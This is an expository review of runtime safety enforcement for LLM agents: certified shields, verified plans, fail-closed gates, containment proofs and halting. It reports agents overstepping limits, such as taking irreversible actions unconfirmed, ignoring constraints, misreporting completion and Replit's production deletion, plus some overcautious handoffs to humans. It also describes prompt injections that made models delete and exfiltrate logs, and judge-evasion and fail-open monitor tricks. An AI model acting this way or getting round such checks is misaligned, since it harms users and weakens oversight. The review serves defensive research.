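The central theorem bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps from the starting state $s_0$. With confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, this probability is at most $\bar V_T(s_0)$ simultaneously for all controllers behind the shield. A controller can be any rule for choosing actions, including one that reads the whole transcript, changes over time or picks at random.

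The proof works backwards from the last step. In each state, the controller chooses among the permitted actions, perhaps at random, so its risk is an average of their risks. That average cannot exceed the largest of those risks, which is the one the recursion uses. The logs serve only as evidence of how the environment responds to each action, which by assumption is the same for every controller. Developers can therefore keep the certificate when they swap the model, as long as they leave the environment, the tools, the permissions, the predicates and the definition of harm unchanged.

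The *ProbGuard* monitor (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces runs to yes-or-no facts, but it learns how often one state follows another in the monitored agent's own runs. Its probabilities therefore depend on both how the environment responds and how that agent tends to act. For a household agent in a simulated kitchen, it can estimate the chance that the agent will leave the stove on. This estimate can be closer to the agent's actual behavior than a worst case over all controllers. But a new model may behave differently, and the old estimate would then no longer apply.

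Because the bound covers every controller, it also holds however an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a filter. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the filter, and in 5 an attack succeeded only with the filter, because blocking changed what the agent did next. Records of unfiltered runs alone are not enough to predict such changes. Baheri and Wei treat the model and the rule for handling blocked calls as a single controller, so their bound holds whether the software halts after a forbidden proposal or asks the model to try again.

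They do not claim that this independence from the controller is new, since shields provide it by construction. They regard *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as the closest earlier work, because it also learns a range of plausible probabilities and computes a shield from that range. According to their comparison, that method samples from a simulator, with a budget for each pair, whereas theirs can use logs from an agent's ordinary work.

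### Deciding what to forbid

The theorem certifies any shield whose bound is within the risk budget $\varepsilon$, and the synthesis algorithm searches for one. It starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes one action in one state at a time until $\bar V_T(s_0)\le\varepsilon$. If any single removal would bring the bound within the budget, the algorithm chooses the one that leaves the bound highest, to avoid restricting the agent more than necessary. Otherwise it chooses the removal that reduces risk most relative to how much it restricts the agent.

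The algorithm weights each removal by how often an example policy that pursues the goal uses that action. Without these weights, the easiest way to make the starting state safe would be to trap the agent. With them, the algorithm first forbids steps into danger that the task never needs. It also chooses removals that leave a route to the goal, as long as at least one such removal reduces the risk. The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many actions to remove and a shield that permits only HALT has a bound of zero.

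The same logs can be used to choose the shield and to certify it. Whether the confidence sets all contain the truth does not depend on the shield, and if they do, the bound holds for every possible shield at once, including the one the algorithm picked. This avoids the usual problem that selecting the best-scoring candidate on a dataset makes its score on that dataset too optimistic.

Baheri and Wei aim for the least restrictive shield but do not claim to find it, and there may be no single one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both keep the probability of harm within a limit and never interfere with a safe controller. Their counterexample has two equally likely states, each offering a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. If the limit is 0.5, a controller may take the harmful action in one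 state but not in both. The shield's decision can depend on the state that came up but not on what the controller would have done in the other, so it has to forbid at least one of the harmful actions. Whichever it forbids, it interferes with some controller that would have stayed within the limit.

### The grid and the file system

The first test environment is a 7×7 grid with an unsafe block of nine cells in the middle and the start and goal in opposite corners. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and an episode lasts at most 16 steps. The true probabilities are known, so Baheri and Wei could compare the certificate with the exact worst case.

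A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 0.10 had a certified risk bound of 0.072 and an exact worst-case risk of 0.009. An adversarial controller that chose the worst moves the shield permitted reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, while without a shield the worst controller reaches it almost every time. In repeat runs on 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound or the budget.

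The certified risk bound is thus about eight times the true risk, and this caution limits what the agent can do. The shield forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but it would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used the observations it discarded.

The file system is closer to real use. The agent's task is to obtain confirmation by reading files and then write to production. It can cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither, so they contain no example of harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from them:

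| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities taken at face value | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Forbid any pair seen fewer than ten times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian confidence bounds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

A shield built directly from the estimates assigns zero probability to anything that never happened in the logs. It forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but the adversary caused harm on every run. The robust method treated the pairs missing from the logs as unknown and forbade those that could lead to harm. It needed to forbid only about four of the 96 pairs (4.2%).

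The method relied on an engineer to identify the danger beforehand, by making "a destructive call has been issued" one of the facts and listing harm among the possible outcomes. The logs supplied evidence that the other actions were safe. Forbidding fewer pairs made no difference to the scripted agent, which completed 99% of its tasks behind each of the five shields.

### Seven controllers behind one shield

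Baheri and Wei then used the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs with language models, without refitting it. They tested three small open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

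Without the shield, the controllers were unsafe in between 0% and 84.7% of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes across all controllers. At 95% confidence, their average rate of harm with the shield is at most 0.29%, and the rate for any one controller is at most 2%.

The largest model was dangerous only when attacked. At the less random setting, it followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. With the shield, the 3B model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Without it, the 3B model kept changing permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the software prompted the model again, the model then obtained the confirmation. Halting at the first forbidden proposal would have prevented this recovery.

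At the same setting, the smallest model met the safety requirement in every run but never completed the task. It always began with the forbidden permission change and ended in HALT.

### Testing the Markov assumption

All of this assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what happens next. To test this, Baheri and Wei check whether the distribution of next states, given the current state and action, still varies with the previous state. If it does, the facts are missing something. They found no violation in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid, or in the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found violations in 4 of the 7 testable pairs.

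Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only pairs that occur often enough in the logs. It also looks back only one state, so it can miss dependence on something earlier. Looking back further requires more data, and adding the previous action to the comparison left no testable pairs on the grid.

They also calculate the effect of a small violation. If the true probabilities can vary with the history by an $L_1$ distance of up to $\eta$, the certificate rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With 16 steps, an $\eta$ of 0.0125 could add up to 0.10, the grid's entire risk budget. The largest difference they measured on the grid was 0.14, and shuffling the data at random often produced differences of similar size. The measurement is therefore far too coarse to establish the accuracy the certificate needs. An engineer who adds facts after seeing such a test should also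 certify the new version on separate logs, because the choice of facts now depends on the old logs.

### A bound on harm alone

The certificate limits only the probability of harm, like the worst-case recursion it builds on. Baheri and Wei prove that a shield permitting only HALT, which they call "safe and useless", has a bound of zero and so satisfies any risk budget. Despite the name reach-avoid, their recursion has no term for reaching the goal. The algorithm uses the goal only when choosing which actions to forbid, preferring removals that keep it reachable. If no such removal reduces risk, the grid version makes the goal unreachable, while the simpler version used for the file system falls back on a shield that permits only HALT.

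A "reachable" goal means only that some permitted sequence of actions could lead to it. That sequence might be unlikely to succeed, and the language model might never choose it.

Degenerate solutions of this kind do occur. Ray calibrated filters based on 23 language-model judges to miss at most 5% of violations. For every judge, calibrating on a small test set produced a threshold that blocked everything. When Ray placed one filter in front of a working agent, successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but the filter blocked 78% of calls and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

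A safety guarantee can include reaching the goal. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action as safe if the best achievable reach-avoid probability afterwards is still at least $1-\theta$, even under the least favourable probabilities consistent with the data. Halting would fail this test unless the target set included the halted state. Because the definition uses the probability that the best controller could achieve, an incompetent controller may still fail at a task that remains possible.

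The same could be done with the confidence sets from the migration example. If we use the worst distribution for success instead of the worst for harm, and let the controller choose well, the best achievable probability of migrating within three steps is at least 0.92 with 1,000 observations per pair. Reporting this limit alongside the certified risk of 0.066 would distinguish a useful shield from one that only halts. Baheri and Wei report no such limit, and their evidence that the shielded agents can work is the success rates in their experiments.

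### Checking the plan first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of completing a task while following rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) separates methods that verify a plan before the agent acts from methods that intercept unsafe actions during the run. SOTERIA does both, and uses the verified plan to help the agent continue after a blocked call.

It needs two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before and after a call. A payment tool's contract, for example, may require a positive amount before the call and a confirmation number after it. A policy specification is a logical formula about the whole sequence of calls. One rule for an airline agent requires that, before every cancellation, the agent checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown. Another requires the amount of a refund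 to derive from a reservation the agent looked up, so that the agent can't invent the figure.

A language model drafts these specifications from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people then check them and add missing ones. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in total.

For each request, a planner built on a language model writes a small program of steps, conditions and tool calls, using ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. An automated theorem prover called Dafny then checks that every call satisfies its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. To check the policy, it adds bookkeeping to the plan to record the order of calls, their inputs and results, and where each value came from. If a plan cancels a reservation without the required check, the record of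 checks is empty at the end of that path and the proof fails. The planner receives the error and can try up to eight more times.

Sometimes no attempted plan passes, and the agent may depart from one that did. A monitor therefore checks every call during the run. It adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if the extended record would break any rule. The agent can then search the remaining steps of the plan for another way forward.

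He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models, and no run with Soteria broke any specification. Counting only tasks completed without a violation, Claude Opus 4.6 without Soteria succeeded at best on 56.0% of airline tasks and 46.5% of retail tasks, compared with 88.0% and 90.4% with it. Part of the gain came from overcoming excessive caution. In retail tasks that required a change to an order, the model without Soteria made the expected change in only 57% of cases and often passed the customer to a human instead.

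The monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that the evaluation uses to measure compliance, so the perfect compliance record shows that the enforcement works, but not that the formulas cover everything the policies require. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

The proof alone was also not enough to ensure compliance. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, adding verification to the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding sub-plans left 12. Switching on the monitor reduced them to zero.

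The improvement in success also varied. On the third benchmark, a set of long file and document tasks, Opus completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria. Without a guardrail it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Whether Soteria's result is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and the best competing monitor 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also made the airline and retail tasks more expensive, in some cases about four times the cost of the unguarded agent.

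Soteria's check that a plan cannot get stuck also doesn't guarantee success, because a plan that ends in a state meaning "cannot proceed safely" still counts as making progress.

### What each method has to know beforehand

| | Baheri and Wei | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The combinations of facts that count as unsafe | Rules about calls, their order and their data |
| Tool behaviour | Every possible outcome of each action in each state | A contract for each tool |
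| Evidence | Logs of ordinary operation | Policy documents and human review |
| Task | A step limit; a goal and an example policy for synthesis | The request and a library of sub-plans |
| Guarantee | A limit on the probability of harm, at a stated confidence | No path of a fully verified plan breaks a rule, if the tools keep their contracts |

The kind of error determines which set of requirements is easier to meet. An agent that invents a refund amount breaks a rule about where data comes from, and Soteria can express that rule directly. The shield in Baheri and Wei's method cannot detect the error unless an engineer has included the amount's origin among the facts or built it into the actions.

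Even when used correctly, a migration tool might destroy data once in a hundred uses. Logs can provide an upper bound on that risk, which the synthesis can compare with the budget. Soteria doesn't use probabilities, so if the tool's contract says the data will stay intact, the proof assumes it will. The monitor checks the result against the contract only after the call, so it can abort the run if they don't match but can't prevent the data loss.

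Both methods still work if the language model changes, because neither the shield nor the monitor depends on how the model chooses its calls. If a tool changes, Baheri and Wei's certificate needs fresh data, possibly thousands of episodes, because the old logs don't describe the new version. For Soteria, someone has to revise the contract, which may take minutes, but the proof will be wrong if the revised contract is wrong.

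## Fail-closed enforcement

Baheri and Wei's shield and Soteria's monitor both decide call by call whether an action goes ahead, and either may lack the facts needed to decide. Computer security has had a rule for this case since 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information in computers. The principle is to deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. They reasoned that this makes mistakes less harmful and easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate user off the list of permitted people, the user can't log in and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the system instead admits everyone except those on an exclusion list, a forgotten name lets an intruder in, possibly without anyone noticing.

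The same reasoning applies to tools. Suppose someone connects a payment tool to the maintenance agent. If the agent can run only the commands on a permitted list, it can't use the tool until an engineer adds it to the list. With a list of forbidden commands instead, the agent can make payments immediately.

### What a gate can enforce

A monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, a result Ray credits to Fred Schneider (2000). This is because a monitor observes only a finite part of a run, which is never enough to show that a liveness property has failed.

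Ray adapts this result to agents. A gate, in his terms, decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, and may allow it, block it or substitute another. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if all the agent's proposals comply. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocks everything would qualify.

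A gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would complete a violation. The gate then blocks every action that would complete a violation and allows all others.

Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. The first caps how much the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. To enforce it, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. The second forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, so the gate only has to remember the revocation. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Deciding whether a text contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, so the gate has to rely on a judge, such as another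 language model, that sometimes errs. The theorem covers this rule only on the assumption that the judge never does.

Such a gate can keep an agent out of the avoid set, but it can't make the agent reach the target set. For example, it can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." A monitor that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, but a gate must allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. A deadline doesn't solve this. "Confirm within an hour" is formally a safety property, since a violation happens at a definite moment, but the hour can still run out while the gate blocks actions.

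The language in which engineers write the rules also affects whether they can check them. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this, though it may be slow, if counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed limit. Spending caps and revocation meet these restrictions, so an engineer can discover before deployment that a cap will never take effect. Ray's restricted language also requires the rules to cover every possible input and treats any omitted case as a violation.

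### The gate as an algorithm

On Thursday, the maintenance agent picks the issue about refunds and proposes to refund a customer €40. The company's rules allow a refund if the customer paid at least that much, nobody has refunded the order already, and the day's refunds stay under €500. A fail-closed gate would handle the proposal like this:

```
decision = REFUSE
try, within 2 seconds:
    call    = parse(proposal)
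    facts   = look_up(payment, earlier refunds, today's total)
    verdict = evaluate(rules, call, facts)
    if facts are complete and recent, and verdict is ALLOW:
        decision = ALLOW
if there was an error or a timeout:
    decision = REFUSE
if decision is ALLOW:
    execute(call)
```

The decision starts as a refusal, and only one line of code can change it. A refusal may block only this call or end the episode, as HALT does in Baheri and Wei's shield. The gate must also be the only route to the payment tool.

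Most of the work lies in recognizing the cases in which the gate doesn't know the answer.

**Missing data.** The search for earlier refunds may return nothing because there were none or because the search failed. Software often represents both results as an empty list, which passes the rule. The gate should accept an empty list only if the database confirmed that the search completed.

**Stale data.** Each fact the gate relies on needs a maximum age. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes two ways a recorded fact can be wrong. Another process may have changed the data since the agent last looked, or a lookup may return the old state after a successful change because some copies of the data lag behind. In the second case, looking again immediately doesn't help, so the gate should keep its own record of a refund it has just allowed and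 refuse another until the database shows the first.

**Timeouts.** If the rule check doesn't finish in time, the gate refuses the action. A timeout in the payment tool is harder to handle because the refund may have gone through before the connection failed. The gate should then record the refund as "unknown" and block a second attempt until it has been established whether the first went through. Cancelling the run may not stop the refund either. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop and timeout functions of current agent frameworks, without any language model, and found that a tool's effect could still occur after the framework had reported a timeout or cancellation. One framework failed closed by refusing to set a timeout on a tool it could not cancel.

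If the checker crashes, a fail-closed gate blocks the action. A common mistake is to write an error handler that logs the crash and lets the program continue, so any bug that crashes the checker also lets the action through.

**Conflicting verdicts.** A refusal should override an approval. In *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), software that runs agents and controls their tools, the gate checks absolute prohibitions and the denials set for the current run before any rule that could allow the call. After that, the first matching rule decides, so a broad permission placed above a narrow prohibition overrides it. With several fallible judges, the gate can block a call whenever any of them objects, which misses fewer violations but blocks harmless actions more often.

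The gate blocks a previously unseen action unless a rule covers it, much as Baheri and Wei's method treated unobserved actions as potentially harmful.

If the model or the judge reports low confidence, the gate refuses or asks a human. High confidence should not count as permission. In the 25 example cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognize when not to act, some models took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation. One picked a value for a missing parameter instead of asking the user, and others identified a constraint but then justified ignoring it. The cases don't measure how often these failures occur, but they are reason enough for the gate to check independently that the confirmation and the parameters exist.

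### One unhandled branch

Agentao's gate handles many of these cases well. It drops malformed calls, and when it asks for confirmation, it executes the call only if the answer is yes. But the last line of the published algorithm allows a call by default if the tool is known, no rule matches the call, and the tool's description doesn't require confirmation. In any mode other than read-only, the gate could therefore allow calls to a newly connected payment tool if whoever registered it forgot to mark it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues intend ambiguous cases to fail closed, though they claim no formal guarantee. Changing the last line from "allow" to "deny" or "ask" would prevent such calls from running without confirmation.

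A branch like this can matter even if it is rarely reached. Suppose the refund checker times out on one call in 200, independently each time, and the gate lets those calls through. A single attempt at a forbidden refund has a 0.5% chance of getting through. But agents often retry after a refusal, and an agent that tries the same refund 100 times has a 39% chance of getting it through. An attacker who can slow the checker enough can cause the timeout deliberately.

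### Proving the layer around the model

A proof must cover every branch, including rare ones that testing can miss. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software around the model without assuming anything about the model itself. It declares the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action, using Dafny, the theorem prover Soteria also uses. Dafny accepts a proof only if the surrounding software behaves correctly for every possible action in every state the software can reach. The proof therefore holds even if the model is badly trained, under attack or trying to escape.

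The proof compares two descriptions of the software. The abstract one specifies which outside effects the policy permits, and the concrete one describes how the software processes actions. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states, and that every step of the concrete version corresponds to an abstract step with the same action and a matching effect. So if the abstract version never produces a forbidden effect, neither does the concrete one, however long it runs.

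They applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with four kinds of action and three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The method has not yet been tried on frameworks with dozens of actions.

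Unlike Baheri and Wei's bound, the theorem covers only which actions get out, and not what a permitted tool then does.

The guarantee also requires every outside effect to pass through the verified software. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof shows little more than that running commands was permitted. The model omits timing and concurrency, so the proof does not rule out the late effects that *Stop Means Stop* found.

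Moon and Varshney also report a subtler failure. In some runs, the template for the safety rules didn't fit the program, and the language model writing the specification could see the program's code. The model left a field empty that one of the rules referred to. That rule was then true however the program behaved, because it had nothing to apply to. The specification passed all three of their quality checks and Dafny accepted the proof, although nothing was monitoring the behaviour the rule was meant to cover.

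### Making a warning stop the run

A system may detect a problem and carry on regardless. Many agents draft a plan, have the model review it, and revise. Developers added the review to improve the work, but the model can also use it to warn that a step looks dangerous. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) examined five widely used agent designs and found that none stops by default when the model gives such a warning. The software records the warning or passes it to the next round, and execution continues. Wang calls this the enforcement gap.

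To measure it, Wang used 50 tasks in areas such as email, file management and personal finance. An attacker added a harmful step to the agent's plan and added it again after every revision. The tasks, attacks and reviewer stayed the same, and Wang varied only whether a warning ended the run. Two language models judged whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

| Test | Attack success, warnings ignored | Attack success, warnings stop the run |
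|---|---|---|
| Pooled set, open and closed models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five closed models, 50 tasks (range) | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| The same five models, 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Three models on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark | 56.2% | 15.4% |

The pooled set is a separate collection of runs, so its figures are not averages across the five closed models. On harmless tasks, stopping on a warning halted only 4 of 250 runs.

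These results are for an attacker who can write directly into the agent's plan. When the harmful instruction arrived in a tool's output instead, it succeeded in only 1.8% of runs with warnings ignored and 0.9% with enforcement, so most of the measured benefit is against the stronger attacker. Wang inspected the code of AutoGen and LangChain, two of the five designs, but ran simulated versions of their loops.

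There were two exceptions to the improvement. With enforcement on, attacks still succeeded in 31.7% of runs with Grok-4.3 on the 200 tasks and in 47.3% of runs with Grok-4 on AgentDojo. Wang attributes both results to reviews that contained no warning the software could recognize. The software let those runs continue, just as it would have if the reviews had approved them. A gate that required an explicit "safe" would have stopped them, along with any harmless runs whose reviews were equally unclear.

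Wang's remedy is a small language model trained to decide whether an ambiguous review means "stop". On synthetic reviews, attacks succeeded 0.71% of the time with the model, compared with 15.0% with keyword rules, but the model also stopped every harmless task on one type of ambiguity. The evaluation counts any output other than the two expected words as "continue". This scoring is cautious because it can only make the results look worse, but the same rule would give a deployed gate another way to fail open.

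Wang also argues that better detection doesn't help if warnings have no effect, which is true almost by definition. The accompanying formula is less convincing. It puts attack success at no less than $1-p_d\,p_e$, where $p_d$ is the probability that the review catches the attack and $p_e$ is the probability that the system then halts. This assumes that every attack succeeds unless the system halts, but about half failed even when warnings were ignored. With Wang's estimate of 0.71 for $p_d$ and perfect enforcement, the formula gives a minimum success rate of 29%, while the pooled rate was 10.8%. The comparison in the table doesn't depend on the formula.

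### Uncertainty that nobody has flagged

All the branches so far begin with a signal, such as an empty field, an old timestamp or an error. If the payment database shows none of these signals but records that the customer paid €40 when they paid €4, even a perfect fail-closed gate allows the refund.

Tools often give no signal when an agent breaks a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes customer-service tools that will cancel a non-refundable booking as long as the request has the right format. The policy against this exists only in a document that the model is supposed to follow. When the model doesn't follow it, the cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report the task as complete. A gate triggered only by tool errors would therefore never block such a cancellation. The paper's remedy is to write the policy as a deterministic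 check that the gate evaluates before the call.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured how much such checks help when the data are wrong. Seven open models had to report counts from services that sometimes failed silently. With no safeguard, they gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Adding a language model as judge barely helped. The error rate was 71.7% when the judge could not see the results of automatic checks that exposed hidden faults in the data, and 71.2% when it could see them but only give advice. The rate fell to 6.1% when the judge had the check results and the software blocked answers accordingly.

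The models detected the warnings but tended to give a number anyway. A short instruction that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, so part of the problem was that the models had no acceptable way to decline.

A judge that is confidently wrong gives no signal either. In Ray's experiments, inserting one short phrase into the judge's input, without changing the action itself, raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. To keep the risk of a missed violation below 5% over a 20-step episode, Ray's simplest method calibrates the judge to miss at most 0.25% of violations at each step. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by $\eta$ at each step, the bound on that risk becomes $0.05+20\eta$. An increase of five percentage points is enough to push the bound to 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

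Reviewers also differ greatly in what they miss. Wang tested ten open models on harmful steps phrased to be hard to notice. Between 16% and 99% of the steps got past the model's own review, depending on the model, and the largest model did worst. Even with enforcement on, an attacker who could try eight variants evaded the best of four defences in more than half of the cases. Fail-closed enforcement does not prevent these failures, because the gate receives an explicit approval. Reducing them requires giving the reviewer more to check, for example by comparing the payment database with the bank's own records.

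### The defaults that agents ship with

In practice, much depends on what an agent may do before anyone configures it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared the safeguards of 21 agent products and frameworks, using public documentation up to April 2026. They sort the default settings into four groups:

| Default | Before anyone changes the settings | Examples |
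|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent may act, and the user has to add restrictions | Aider |
| Partial | Common actions go ahead, and riskier ones need approval | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | The user has to grant access first | Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI |
| Tiered | Some layers are closed and others open | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

Some products fall into more than one group. The comparison lists Copilot CLI and Cursor under stricter defaults, but it also lists as open a Copilot CLI mode that skips all approvals and a similar mode in Cursor. The default therefore describes only the setting a user starts with.

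Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident they examined to open defaults. Their main example is the Replit agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, after a configuration gave it write access to production during a development task. They don't say how many incidents they examined, and public reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong.

The more important finding is that even closed defaults become more permissive with use. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask the user to approve actions while the agent works, and a single coding task can produce dozens of requests. Many products therefore offer an "always allow" button, which stops the agent from asking for that approval again, either temporarily or permanently. Users rarely revoke these permissions, so they accumulate. Only two of the systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, gave users a real way to narrow the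 agent's scope again, and none showed how far it had widened during a session.

This conclusion comes from how the products work. Wang and colleagues did not follow users over time, so the speed of the drift is unknown, and vendors may have changed their settings since April. Still, even if a gate enforces its rules perfectly, the list of permitted actions can grow until the gate blocks very little.

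A fixed boundary avoids some of this. In a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, the software can approve every action and ask only when the agent tries to access something outside the sandbox. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this reduced approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing works only if the sandbox excludes the right things, such as the production database's password.

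The drift matters more when the agent runs unattended. Suppose a developer at the maintenance company spends Monday on the postcode bug and, after the tenth permission request, clicks "always allow" for database commands. If that permission outlasts the session, it still applies on Thursday night, when the loop starts the agent on refunds and nobody is there to ask.

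## What happens after a halt, and what halting costs

When a gate blocks a call or ends an episode, it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Baheri and Wei's certificate assumes that halting is always possible and harmless. That assumption is false for many systems, so an engineer has to check it for each one.

### When stopping is safe

A safe stop is a state that the system can reach at once and hold indefinitely without causing harm. A car at motorway speed can't reach one at once because it needs distance to brake, and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous.

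Software can stop instantly, but a halt may leave the system in a bad state. Suppose the maintenance agent renames a column in the customer database, and the gate halts the agent before it updates the code that reads that column. The website breaks. If the agent also holds a lock on the table, no other program can write to the table until someone releases the lock. One remedy is a transaction, in which the database applies either all of a group of changes or none, so a halt in the middle restores the old state. But a transaction can't undo an email or a deployment. The other remedy is to order the steps so that the website works after each one. The agent would add the new column, copy the data, switch the code to the new column, and only then delete the old one.

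Some stops are harmless for only a limited time. If the agent deletes old log files every night, halting it does no harm on the first night, but after two weeks the disk may fill up and stop the shop from taking orders. Stopped cars can also become a problem. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. An engineer who relies on such a stop has to know how long it stays harmless and who will take over before that time runs out.

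A halt that is harmless in one copy of a system can be harmful when hundreds of copies halt at once. This can happen if the copies fail closed and share a checker, a database or a power grid, because they can all lose it in the same minute.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask the company to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

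Waymo told the California regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area affected by the outage between noon and 11 p.m. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts reported these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which exceeds the number Waymo said were operating there. Many cars probably stopped more than once.

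People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. More cars may have done so, since San Francisco told the regulator that its records can't show the full effect on emergency response.

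Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* describes one dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. Some cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

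Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A parking space is a much safer place to stop than a junction, but a car has to keep driving to reach one. The company responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

### Blocking one call and asking again

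The least demanding alternative is to refuse the call, continue the episode and let the agent propose something else. This works if a delay is acceptable and the agent can find a permitted way to proceed. Three experiments measured the downsides of this approach, with very different results.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated medical evacuation planning in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. Their gate applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, checks the rules there, and executes the call only if it passes, so a refused call leaves the simulated world unchanged. The planner in the main test was a simple program that had the travel times but not the rules on releasing patient records. It tried the next facility if the gate refused a destination, and requested any missing authorization.

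Without the gate, the planner broke a rule in 77.0% of 400 episodes and delivered the record in all 400. With the gate, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85.0%. The gate refused at least one call in 308 episodes. Of these, 248 still ended in a permitted delivery and 60 ended in failure. The gate added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

In 79 of the 400 episodes, no permitted route to the goal existed. A correct gate has to let such a mission fail, so Kekatos and colleagues regard the lost deliveries as a necessary consequence of the guarantee. They don't explain why only 60 episodes failed. Perhaps the record contained no protected data in the other 19, so the release rules didn't apply. The experiment varied the presence of protected data independently, and the numbers would be consistent with this explanation.

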